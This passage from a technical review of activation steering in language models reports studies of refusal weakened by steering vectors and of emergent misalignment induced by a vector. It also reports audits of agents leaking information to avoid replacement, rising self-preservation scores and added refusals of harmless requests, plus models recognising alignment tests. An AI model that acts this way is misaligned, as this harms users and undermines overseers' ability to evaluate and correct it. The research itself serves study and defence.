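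The learned methods also depend more on data. With 24 labelled examples per concept, all-layer PSR improved the AxBench score by 0.91 on the 9B model and 0.63 on the 2B, while prompting, which needs no examples, improved it by 1.06 and 0.79. LoRA improved it by 0.09 on the 9B model. HyperSteer and difference in means kept more of their full effect with few examples. HyperSteer's network had already learned from many other concepts, which probably explains its result.

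### Other languages

The same researchers tested whether adaptors built from English examples work when the user writes in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. They used 50 concepts and 20 instructions, translated into each language, and kept each method's strength fixed. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B. Concept gain and lost relevance are changes from the unsteered model in the same language, on the 0-to-2 scale. The last column shows the improvement in AxBench score in the four other languages as a percentage of the improvement in English.

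| Method | Concept gain, English | Lost relevance, English | Lost relevance, other languages | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 95% |
| All-layer PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 96% |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 94% |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 88% |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 80% |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 76% |
| RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 76% |
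| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 70% |

The concepts mostly carried over, but the steered answers drifted further from the question. On the 2B model, most methods lost more of their improvement. HyperSteer and RePS kept 57%, difference in means 46% and FLAS 43%, compared with 92% for all-layer PSR and 100% for prompting.

A high percentage can also reflect a small improvement in English. A direction taken from a linear probe kept 123% of its English improvement on the 9B model, but that improvement was only 0.21. A model with an adaptor could also pass a check in English for whether the concept appears while its answers in Korean no longer address the question.

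### Safety behaviours change together

Some of the most serious side effects involve safety training. The benchmark *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) measures how steering one safety-related behaviour at a time affects nine areas of safety. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* cites it as evidence that such behaviours are entangled, so steering one can change another.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, describe three further cases. Vectors made to add ordinary behaviours, such as answering in JSON or refusing fewer innocent requests, left models more vulnerable to attempts to bypass their safeguards. Difference-in-means vectors for various behaviours had the same effect, and even random vectors weakened refusal. Refusal may therefore be fragile in general, and a developer who steers a model for a harmless purpose has reason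 to test its safeguards again.

Cao and colleagues then tested whether a steering vector can cause emergent misalignment. This is a known effect of fine-tuning, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on insecure code, ran the copy and the original on the same prompts, and averaged the differences between their hidden states. They scaled up this average and added it to the original model while it answered harmful requests on many subjects. The table shows the percentage of requests in one benchmark that received a harmful and coherent answer.

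| Model | Original | Fine-tuned copy | Original with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

On a second benchmark, the vector again produced the highest rate of harmful answers for all six models, from 15% to 62%. The steered models' harmful answers could be harder to spot, because they contained fewer stray references to code than the fine-tuned copies' answers. On Qwen3.5 27B, vectors learned from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips also raised the rate.

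The scaling may explain how a vector could have a larger effect than the fine-tuning it came from, since the scaled vector pushed the hidden states further. The exact rates are uncertain, because a separate series of tests on Qwen3.5 27B at the same nominal strength gave 12.8% instead of 23.3%.

These benchmarks mostly measure whether a model refuses direct requests for harmful help. Earlier research on emergent misalignment stressed that a misaligned model may still refuse such requests but give disturbing answers to open questions. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a vector learned from one narrow subject can weaken refusal across many others, but weaker evidence that it changes the model's general outlook.

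Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect, so the content of the training data mattered. Few people would build an adaptor from deliberately bad examples, but they might download one. They couldn't find the problem by reading the adaptor's file, which is just numbers, or by testing the original model. Cao and colleagues conclude that safety tests should test the model with its adaptor switched on.

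### What a sound test needs

A trained adaptor can appear to work even though any disturbance of the same size would have helped as much. Kirin (2026) gives an example in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Classifiers could predict from the model's hidden states, to some extent, whether an answer would be correct. Kirin tried seven ways of using such signals to steer the model, including an adaptor trained by reinforcement learning to raise the success rate.

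That adaptor earned higher rewards during training. On 12 tasks kept out of training, with four answers each, it scored 0.479, compared with 0.458 for a random direction of the same size and 0.438 for the model without steering. If each answer counts as either right or wrong, these scores mean 23, 22 and 21 correct answers out of 48, so the trained adaptor beat the random direction by one answer.

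The test was also too small to settle the question. With 48 answers on each side, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 10 percentage points, and confirming a real advantage of 2 points would take thousands of answers. Kirin therefore reports no reliable effect and notes that the pushes may have been too weak to have one.

A random direction is a fair control only if it has the same length as the adaptor and is added at the same layer and token positions. This control is especially important in tests of refusal, because random vectors can weaken refusal too. A stricter control repeats the whole training procedure with shuffled labels. Kirin did this with a LoRA trained so that adding a certain direction would accompany correct answers. On 90 new questions, adding the direction raised the success rate by 0.8 points after training on real labels and lowered it by 1.1 points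 after training on shuffled labels, a difference well within the margin of error.

Comparisons also need to match how coherent the answers are. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, harmful answers became more common as the strength rose, then disappeared at the highest strength, where only 4 of the model's 313 answers were still coherent. An adaptor meant to reduce a bad behaviour can likewise appear to succeed by making answers incoherent. Suppose a model lies in 30 of 100 answers, and with the adaptor in only 10, but 60 of the steered answers are gibberish. The lying rate among the 40 readable answers is 25%, so most of the apparent improvement comes from the gibberish. Researchers can avoid this by adjusting each method's strength until the answers are equally coherent, as Heyman and Vandeputte did in their persona tests, or by plotting effect against quality across the full range of strengths.

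Training an adaptor, choosing its strength and testing it should each use different questions. SteerScope chose each method's strength on the same English prompts it used for evaluation, and acknowledges that this may make its results slightly optimistic. Tests should also go beyond new questions of the same kind, because Tan and colleagues' vectors weakened when the instructions changed, and the language tests revealed losses that English questions would have missed.

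Finally, tests of an adaptor need to have the model write its own answers. Teacher forcing, which takes less compute, feeds the model a finished answer and measures the probability the model assigns to each token. One of Kirin's adaptors made the correct answer more probable under teacher forcing, but had no effect on eight tasks when the model wrote freely. In free writing, each token depends on the ones the model has already chosen, so an adaptor's small effect can fade, or errors can build up until the text becomes incoherent. Multiple-choice scores, like those in Tan and colleagues' and Braun's experiments, are useful for finding inputs where a vector has the opposite of its intended effect, but they also miss problems in free writing, such as an invented fact in a summary.

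## Can it reduce misaligned behaviour?

Adaptors have reduced misaligned behaviour in tests, mostly on small models, but they also made the models somewhat less useful. The most direct evidence comes from *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026), which trained adaptors on material derived from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models.

They first tried training on attacks that a model had either refused or fallen for, but the results carried over poorly to new attacks. They then switched to documents that show good conduct and contain no harmful requests. Claude Opus 5 wrote these in four steps:

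1. Extract principles from each section of the constitution.
2. Invent scenarios that put each principle under pressure.
3. Write a document about each scenario, then revise it with the constitution at hand.
4. Score the documents, so that a filter can drop weak ones and any that mention Claude or Anthropic.

This produced about 18,000 documents, totalling 45 million tokens. Around 2,000 are conversations in which a user asks for advice on a dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by getting round an oversight rule. The rest are stories about an AI character that behaves well.

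The same process then produced a matched control set from an invented handbook on "careful work". The handbook covers topics such as mistakes and thoroughness, but not ethics, honesty, harm or AI.

Lowet and Kurzeja trained one adaptor on each set, using the ordinary next-token prediction loss. They tried two forms, a gated vector at every layer and a rank-4 LoRA left unmerged so its strength could be adjusted. They trained both forms using the base version of Qwen3.5 4B, then inserted them into the finished chat model without further training.

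### Subtracting the control

An adaptor trained on the constitution documents also learns how machine-written stories and advice sound. If f_C(h) is its change to the hidden state and f_K(h) is the control adaptor's change, the final adaptor computes

h′ = h + α[f_C(h) − f_K(h)]

Suppose the first number in a toy hidden state tracks values and the second tracks writing style. If the constitution adaptor adds (2, 3) and the control adds (0, 3), subtracting the control from the constitution adaptor leaves (2, 0), so the style change cancels out.

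Subtracting one adaptor from the other removes the style change only if both learn the style in the same way, so there is good reason to start them from identical values. A rank-4 LoRA initially responds to four random directions in a 4,096-dimensional input space. Two sets drawn separately would be almost perpendicular, so the two modules would respond to different parts of their input, and subtracting one would leave both style changes in place. The gated vectors avoid this problem because they always start from the same values.

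Subtracting the control adaptor might help simply because it adds refusal. The control adaptor alone made the model easier to attack, so it may have learned the opposite of refusal. Lowet and Kurzeja tested this and found that the control's directions were almost perpendicular to a refusal direction, and that running the control at a strength of −1 also made the model easier to attack. These results rule out the simplest version of this explanation, but they don't prove that subtraction cancels only style.

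### What the adaptors prevented

In the misalignment audits, Claude Sonnet 5 played the users and tools for up to 15 turns, and Claude Opus 5 graded six kinds of bad behaviour from 1 to 10. In the agent scenarios, the tested model handled email for a fictional company and could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being replaced. The researchers also ran several categories of attack meant to extract harmful help. The table gives averages for Qwen3.5 4B, over three training runs for each trained adaptor. Lower numbers are better throughout.

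| | Misalignment in audits | Leaked information (%) | Single-turn attacks that worked (%) | Multi-turn attacks that worked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.3 | 39.3 | 34.9 | 97.1 |
| Safety prompt | 5.6 | 41.0 | 13.0 | 93.1 |
| Shortened constitution as prompt | 6.0 | 20.6 | 11.5 | 95.2 |
| Refusal vector (difference in means) | 3.9 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 89.5 |
| Control only, gated | 6.2 | 15.2 | 56.9 | 93.3 |
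| Constitution only, gated | 5.0 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 81.4 |
| Constitution minus control, gated | 2.8 | 2.5 | 11.5 | 67.4 |
| Constitution minus control, LoRA | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 67.0 |

Subtracting the adaptors lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by about 30 percentage points, compared with 8 for the refusal vector and 2 to 4 for the prompts. Two thirds of multi-turn attacks still worked with the adaptors subtracted.

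The adaptors also remained more effective than the prompts in long contexts. The researchers put up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and one type of single-turn attack. As the filler grew, the prompts protected the model less, until it did worse with them than without them. The adaptors, which act on every token, continued to protect it.

In the audits, the largest reductions were in helping with harmful requests, reinforcing delusions, and deferring to users against better judgement. Unfaithful reasoning improved much less. Self-preservation got worse with the gated constitution adaptor, rising from 2.0 to 4.0, then fell to 2.3 after the subtraction. The control alone had left this score unchanged, so the subtraction can't have lowered it by cancelling a shared effect. The scores are rough because each behaviour had only ten scenarios, but the increase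 in self-preservation appeared in all three runs.

### What they cost in usefulness

| | Harmless requests refused (%) | Coding (%) | Tool use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5.0 | 45.8 | 78.3 |
| Safety prompt | 10.3 | 44.4 | 76.9 |
| Shortened constitution as prompt | 13.0 | 44.9 | 71.6 |
| Refusal vector (difference in means) | 15.1 | 43.9 | 77.4 |
| Control only, gated | 3.5 | 37.4 | 44.9 |
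| Constitution only, gated | 25.1 | 35.3 | 49.7 |
| Constitution minus control, gated | 25.8 | 38.1 | 65.2 |
| Constitution minus control, LoRA | 24.3 | 25.0 | 64.0 |

Lowet and Kurzeja report that refusals rose by 10 to 18 percentage points, about as much as with the refusal vector. The rise varied by test set, with refusals going from 5% to about 25% on XSTest, the set of harmless questions in the table, and rising by 6 to 8 points on a harder set, where the model already refused 76% of the time. Knowledge and maths scores fell by only 2 to 5 points.

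For both forms of the adaptor, the training run that best resisted multi-turn attacks also refused the most harmless questions, 37% and 40% on XSTest. So some of the protection is general caution, but not all of it, because the LoRA version gave a better trade-off than the refusal vector between resisting these attacks and answering harmless requests at every strength tested. The gated version resisted these attacks better only at a strength of 1 or more, where it also refused more.

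The loss in tool use makes the agent results harder to interpret, because a leak counts only if the model makes the tool call that sends the information. The gated control adaptor, which had learned nothing about values, cut leaking from 39.3% to 15.2% while badly damaging tool use. Some of that drop may have happened because the model had stopped using its tools properly. But this can't explain all of the results, because in the best run of the subtracted gated adaptor, leaking fell to 0.8% while tool use fell by only 7 points.

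### How far to trust these results

The model in these tests was small, with 4 billion parameters. The researchers repeated the tests on three other models with up to 8 billion parameters, training each adaptor once, and found somewhat smaller and more variable effects. On Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting the gated adaptor produced degenerate text in the agent scenarios.

The misalignment tests are also fairly close to the training material. The researchers chose principles for the advice conversations by asking for ones that would counteract an AI "willing to take extreme action to advance its interests", and the agent scenarios test for very similar behaviour. The results on attacks are better evidence of generalisation, because the training documents look nothing like attacks.

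Claude models wrote the documents, ran the audits and graded most of the answers. Lowet and Kurzeja reviewed a sample of the attack grades by hand. For the agent scenarios and refusals, they got qualitatively identical results when they used Opus 5 instead of Sonnet 5 as the grader. But both graders are Claude models, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* raises the same objection to Anthropic's own evaluations.

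The study did not include attacks optimised against the adaptor's own parameters. Lowet and Kurzeja say they designed the adaptor for a company that serves a model over an API and controls how it runs, so outsiders wouldn't have those parameters. That is reasonable for such a company, but the study doesn't show how well the adaptor would resist these attacks in a model that anyone can download.

They also did not compare the adaptor with training the whole model on the constitution, and they suspect the adaptor will add less when a developer has already done more of that training. In its favour, they point out that a developer can move the adaptor from one version of a model to another. A monitoring system could also raise the adaptor's strength for a suspicious user instead of ending the conversation.

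### Adjusting the output scores instead

In work at Apple, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, left the hidden states alone. Their module reads the hidden states and produces its own score for every possible next token. The system then mixes these scores, z_adaptor, with the model's own scores, z_model, and converts the result to probabilities:

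softmax[λ · z_model + (1 − λ) · z_adaptor]

With λ = 1, only the original model's scores count, and with λ = 0, only the module's do. If the model scores "Sure" at 2 and "Sorry" at 0, it would output "Sure" 88% of the time on its own. If the module scores them at −1 and 3, the mixed scores at λ = 0.5 are 0.5 and 1.5, and the probability of "Sure" drops to 27%. The module serves the same purpose as a steering adaptor, but it isn't one in the strict sense because it never changes a layer's output.

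A second module also reads the model's hidden states and classifies each prompt as safe or unsafe. Safe prompts get λ = 1, so the original model answers them alone. Unsafe prompts get a lower λ, which was 0 in the results below. The researchers trained the scoring module on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They tried two versions of it: a small network that runs beside the model, and fine-tuned copies of the model's last two layers.

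| | MT-Bench (conversation) | MMLU (knowledge, %) | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) | JailbreakBench (safety, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 7.07 | 51.2 | 0.58 | 15 |
| LoRA safety training | 6.37 | 46.0 | 0.04 | 66 |
| Small network with classifier | 6.89 | 48.7 | 0.04 | 74 |
| Copied layers with classifier | 7.07 | 50.2 | 0.11 | 55 |

StrongREJECT measures how useful a model's answers to harmful requests are. The small network lowered the model's StrongREJECT score by 93% and kept 98% of its original MT-Bench score. LoRA achieved the same safety gain but kept only 90% of the MT-Bench score.

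Much of the reduction comes from the classifier. Without it, the small network's best setting lowered the StrongREJECT score by only 45% and kept 91% of the MT-Bench score. Relying more on the network's own scores quickly made the text worse. With the classifier, the network writes the answers to unsafe prompts entirely by itself. Unhelpful answers of any kind score low on StrongREJECT, so some of the 93% reduction may come from poor writing. The copied layers write better, so their 81% reduction is easier to interpret.

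Zephyr had no safety training, so it had a lot of room to improve, and a current chat model would probably gain less. The method also depends on the classifier recognising unsafe prompts. Krishna and colleagues reply that a developer can replace a bad classifier without changing the rest of the method, and suggest making λ vary smoothly with the estimated danger. Their safety tests all concern harmful requests from users, so they are evidence about misuse and not about a model pursuing bad aims of its own.

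### Steering a single trait

An adaptor can also target one trait. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) steered along a single honesty direction. This significantly raised scores on the honesty benchmark MASK and suppressed deception in a multi-agent version of the game Among Us. It also restored honesty in a model that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned.

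The persona vectors method, introduced in 2025, automatically finds directions for traits. It needs only a written description of the trait, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The vector is an ordinary difference in means. Developers can subtract it while the model runs, or only measure it to monitor the model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure could not extract vectors for some traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model sometimes worked instead.

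A third use is preventative steering, in which developers add the vector for an unwanted trait while they fine-tune the model, then remove it afterwards. If the training data would push the model toward flattery, for example, the vector already supplies that push, so training changes the weights less in that direction. Removing the vector should then remove most of the flattery.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) audited this method on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models were fine-tuned on data that encourages either sycophancy or hallucination, while vectors of increasing strength were applied. General knowledge and coherence hardly suffered, but safety changed a lot in the hallucination runs. The success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 61–91% without the vector to 4–22% at the highest strength,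 while the hallucination score stayed at 70% or more on every model. Much of the drop in harmful responses may come from restoring refusals, since fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have made the models less likely to refuse.

For sycophancy, the two safety benchmarks gave different results. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on the first benchmark and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on the second. On Qwen2.5 14B, it stayed at 48% on the first and rose from 42% to 59% on the second. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise, but a developer who checked only the first benchmark would have missed the largest increase. Cao and colleagues showed that steering can also cause broad misalignment.

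### Keeping a model in character

Chat models normally answer as a helpful assistant, but they can slip out of this role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost. They subtracted the average hidden state for these characters from the average for the model's normal answers. The model's position along the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how close it is to its usual persona.

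In simulated conversations, the models stayed in character during coding and writing tasks but drifted out of it when users talked through emotional problems or pressed the models about their own consciousness. In one case, Qwen3 32B said "You're not losing touch with reality" to a user whose family was worried about them.

To prevent such drift, the researchers set a minimum, τ, for the hidden state's position along the axis. If the state falls below τ, the method moves it the shortest distance needed to reach τ, as in DIAL, but with the direction and threshold fixed in advance. They call this activation capping, although it sets a floor. They set τ at the 25th percentile of positions across normal and role-playing answers, and applied the capping at 8 neighbouring layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B.

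Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on attacks that ask the model to adopt a harmful persona, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, so the figure is probably a little optimistic. When they replayed the worrying conversations with capping, the models stopped encouraging delusions and suggested that isolated users seek contact with other people.

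Capping keeps a model close to its normal persona, which is not quite the same as keeping it harmless. Lu and colleagues found that the "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the assistant persona, but only the demon role led to many harmful answers. If a model's normal persona were misaligned, capping would presumably preserve the misalignment.

The threshold also depends on language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis for Qwen3 32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, the model's normal state fell below the English threshold, so a cap calibrated in English would alter ordinary answers, especially in languages with little training text. Yoo and colleagues recommend calibrating each language separately.

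### What laboratories have said

Little seems to be public about steering in deployed models. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, described putting capping into production as an open challenge. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed classifiers that read hidden states to catch attacks, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, but these only monitor the model.

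The clearer examples come from testing. Anthropic used interpretability methods in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card published with the model. Steering is used partly to deal with models that recognise tests, because a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* recounts how the outside evaluator Apollo found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could identify many of its alignment tests as tests.

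Steering can weaken a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that subtracting a vector for test awareness from Sonnet 4.5 raised its measured misalignment from 0% to 8%. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic as finding that such steering modestly increased some misaligned behaviour in that model, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions. Anthropic suggested that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Its other explanation was that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would also guard against misuse in real use.

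The same doubt applies to constitutional adapters. Lowet and Kurzeja acknowledge that models may recognise their tests. An adaptor trained on stories about an AI that does the right thing under pressure might also make a staged dilemma easier for the model to spot. Repeating the audits and agent scenarios with test awareness suppressed would show how much of the improvement remains.

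## How much does it add to the cost of running the model?

An adaptor usually adds well under 1% to a model's arithmetic, but the measured slowdown ranges from almost nothing to several times the original delay, depending mostly on the software that runs the model. Adaptors also take up memory, and serving many users who each want a different adaptor adds further work.

### Counting the operations

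A model about the size of Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. It performs about 16 billion operations per token, because each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition.

Adding a steering vector at one layer takes 4,096 additions, if the software multiplies v by α in advance. LoReFT multiplies by three small matrices, R, W and Rᵀ. Each has rd entries and takes 2rd operations, so the total is 6rd, or 98,304 operations per layer at rank 4. A full d-by-d matrix takes 2d², or 33.6 million operations. The table gives the totals for all 32 layers and assumes each number takes two bytes of memory.

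| Adaptor at every layer | Operations per token | Share of the model's own | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | 0.13 million | 0.0008% | 0.26 MB |
| Gated vector | 0.52 million | 0.003% | 0.52 MB |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | 3.1 million | 0.02% | 2.1 MB |
| Bottleneck module, rank 8 | 4.2 million | 0.03% | 4.2 MB |
| Full d-by-d matrix | 1.07 billion | 6.7% | 1.07 GB |

Only the full matrix is expensive. Even *DIAL*'s network, with 20.6 million parameters, is only about 0.2% of the size of Gemma 2 9B.

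### Folding the adaptor into the weights

Engineers can remove even this overhead for some adaptors by folding them into the model. Some models already add a list of constants, called a bias, to the MLP's output. In those models, engineers can merge a constant vector added after a block into the bias, so it requires no extra computation. Llama models have no such bias, so an engineer has to create one, but software can usually add it in the same step as the matrix multiplication before it.

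A linear map on the MLP's output also folds exactly, as shown earlier, because the output matrix W_d can absorb it. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, use this to build an adaptor that treats tokens differently at no running cost. They train a classifier with a quadratic score,

f(x) = xᵀWx + w · x + b

and move each hidden state in the direction that raises the score fastest. With a symmetric W, that direction is 2Wx + w, so

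x′ = x + α(2Wx + w) = (I + 2αW)x + αw

This is a fixed matrix times x, plus a constant. For example, if x is a single number and the score is −x² + 6x, the slope is 6 − 2x. With α = 0.25, the rule becomes x′ = 0.5x + 1.5, which moves 1 up to 2 and 5 down to 4. Both get closer to the peak at 3, whereas a fixed vector would push both in the same direction. Zhu and Khalili also prove that, among smooth scores, only polynomials of degree two or less give a rule that is a fixed matrix times x, plus a constant.

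On Llama 3.1 8B, the original model and the folded version both generated 2,636.7 tokens per second. With an ordinary, unfolded vector, the model generated 2,629.1 tokens per second, which is 0.3% slower, and processed prompts 0.9% more slowly. So folding saves very little time compared with a well-implemented vector. Its practical advantage is that it produces an ordinary model file, which any serving software can run.

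The quadratic adaptor also worked slightly better than a constant one. In Zhu and Khalili's truthfulness test on Llama 2 7B, 41.6% of answers were true with the quadratic adaptor, compared with 39.5% with difference in means, which adds the same vector for every input. When they replaced the quadratic adaptor's varying vector with its average, the figure fell to 38.6%, so the gain came from adjusting the vector to each input.

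A linear map on the residual stream cannot be folded in this way. After a block, the map has to multiply both a and MLP(a). W_d can absorb the multiplication of MLP(a), but a arrives along the skip connection, which has no weights to change. Zhu and Khalili acknowledge this limit. Of the seven sites they compared, the residual stream just before attention gave the best multiple-choice score for truthfulness, though by a small margin (30.0%, against 26.7% to 28.3% at the others). An adaptor at that site would have to run as a separate step.

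Gates can't be folded into the model's weights either, because no single matrix and constant can reproduce them. An adaptor that acts only on the prompt can't be folded in because folded weights apply to every token, including those the model generates.

Folding also means that changing the strength α requires new weights. Per-user settings take more memory too, because each user with a different folded map would need their own copy of the MLP output matrices, which take up about 3.8 GB in Llama 3.1 8B. An unfolded rank-8 module at every layer takes about 4 MB per user.

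### Why the delay can exceed the arithmetic

To generate one token, a GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory, about 16 GB for an 8B model. When it handles a single request, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic. The few megabytes an adaptor adds hardly affect the speed, but its extra operations do, because the computer has to start each one on the GPU, and starting a very small operation can take longer than performing it.

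Serving software such as vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, avoids most of this delay by recording the sequence of operations in advance as a "CUDA graph", which the GPU can replay without waiting for the main processor. Many research tools steer a model by interrupting it between layers, which makes such a recording impossible. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which describes a plug-in for this purpose, reports that standard vLLM prevents most methods that change hidden states.

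*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) measured how much steering slows Llama 3.1 8B on A100 GPUs. Compared with plain vLLM, steering a single layer raised the average delay per token by 154% with a research tool called NNsight and by 443% with another, TransformerLens. Part of that increase comes from giving up vLLM's other optimisations. The paper's own system, also called OrigaMI, builds the steering into the recorded graph and raised the delay by 1.2%.

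The added arithmetic explains little of the slowdown in an earlier system, *EasySteer*. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) added steering to vLLM and tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with one A6000 GPU. They used vectors of zeros so that steering wouldn't change the length of the answers. The table gives tokens per second for answers of up to 2,048 tokens, with the loss of speed in brackets. In the last column, vLLM fills the batch continuously with new requests.

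| | One request at a time | Many requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67.8 | 7,563 |
| One vector at one layer | 58.6 (14%) | 7,244 (4%) |
| One vector at every layer | 56.8 (16%) | 7,074 (6%) |
| Three vectors at every layer | 52.3 (23%) | 6,854 (9%) |

Steering with one vector at one layer of this model adds about 1,500 operations to roughly 3 billion, but it reduced the speed of a single request by 14%. Steering all 28 layers took only slightly longer than steering one, so most of the slowdown here seems to be a fixed overhead from running the steering software. With answers of up to 128 tokens, though, the loss of speed for a single request rose from 11% when steering one layer to 21% when steering every layer.

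Xu and colleagues report that EasySteer is 11 to 22 times faster than older steering tools when handling many requests at once. EasySteer is built on vLLM, which handles such loads much better than the software the other tools are built on. With one request at a time, EasySteer was 1.6 to 2 times faster. It has since added a mode that works inside the recorded graph, and Blum and colleagues found its overhead about as low as OrigaMI's for simple vectors. More complex steering, including conditional steering, falls back on a slower mode that can cut throughput by up to 39%, so a gate that needs almost no arithmetic can still slow the model considerably.

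Small steps repeated at every layer can also delay the start of an answer. Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, measured an older method that adds a vector at every layer and then restores the hidden state's original length. On Llama 3.2 3B, the first token took 1.45 to 1.47 times as long to appear, although the number of operations barely changed.

### Extra passes through the model

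Some adaptors are small but require a lot of extra computation. *SteerVLM* (2025) describes a module for a 7B model that reads both images and text. The module compares steered hidden states with unsteered ones, so the model must process the input twice. Without any optimisation, GPU time on an A30 rose from 137 to 372 milliseconds. The researchers attribute most of the increase to the second pass and think it could partly overlap with the first.

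"Classifier-free guidance" runs the model twice for every token, with and without an instruction, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. How much the second pass slows generation depends on the batch size. *DIAL* compares this approach with DIAL and with FLAS, the method based on a velocity field, on Gemma 2 9B with an H200 GPU. The table shows throughput in vLLM as a share of the unsteered model's, for 128-token answers.

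| Requests in the batch | 1 | 32 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 86% | 66% | 47% | 41% |
| FLAS | 85% | 84% | 85% | 86% |
| DIAL | 99% | 96% | 98% | 97% |

With one request, the GPU can read the weights once and use them for both predictions, so doubling the arithmetic reduces throughput by only 14%. With 256 requests, the GPU has no spare capacity, and throughput falls by more than half. In EasySteer, by contrast, batching made the loss smaller. Delays from starting small operations are most noticeable with few requests and extra arithmetic with many, so an engineer who measures only one batch size could pick the wrong method.

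DIAL's time per token was within about 1% of the unsteered model's at every batch size. Its throughput was slightly lower, mostly because it processes the written instruction before the answer begins.

A fixed delay of this kind matters more when answers are short. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) choose which layers to steer for each prompt. A second model summarises the prompt as a list of numbers, and a small network uses the list to rank the layers. The system then tries steering one layer, two layers and so on until the effect stops growing. They timed this on Llama 3 8B, running one request at a time on an RTX PRO 6000.

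| | Choosing layers (ms) | Each token (ms) | Total for 200 tokens (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 14.84 | 2,986 |
| Same layers for every prompt | 4 | 14.94 | 3,011 |
| Layers chosen for each prompt | 76 | 15.02 | 3,081 |

The totals include a short pass to get a yes-or-no answer before the explanation. Over 200 tokens, choosing the layers made the whole process 3.2% slower than no steering. By the same figures, a 10-token answer would take about 36% longer. The second model also uses 2.2 GB of memory.

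It isn't clear that this is worth the extra computation. Nelwan and Wicaksono also tried a simpler system, which predicts whether "yes" or "no" fits the target trait and uses that prediction to pick one of two fixed sets of layers. With the same rule for when to stop adding layers, the simpler system did at least as well in 19 of 24 comparisons.

### Serving many users at once

A server processes tokens from many conversations together, as the rows of one table. If every user has the same adaptor, the software applies it to all the rows. If users have different vectors, the software looks up the right one for each row, which is still fairly simple. Mixing vectors, gates and bottleneck modules is harder because each type needs its own operations.

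OrigaMI tracks which adaptors apply to each request, and each adaptor skips the requests it doesn't apply to. Blum and colleagues tested nine programs that steer or monitor a model, one at a time, on models with 8 to 123 billion parameters and a server kept full of requests. Throughput fell by 1.8% on average. With six programs active together on Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by 9.7%, and it recovered when the researchers switched them off. Without this kind of support, changing the set of adaptors in a recorded graph requires restarting the server, which took 28 seconds for the 8B model.

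Adaptors can also interfere with caching. A server stores the keys and values that attention computes for each token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Conversations that begin with the same long prompt can share one stored copy. But an adaptor that acts on the prompt changes what later layers store, so users with different adaptors can no longer share that copy. OrigaMI doesn't yet support different adaptors on the same stored prompt. A developer could keep the shared copy by steering only the generated tokens, if the adaptor still works that way.

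If a user moves a slider to change the steering strength partway through a conversation, the stored keys and values still reflect the old strength. The server must either process the conversation again or continue with a mixture of values computed at the old and new strengths.

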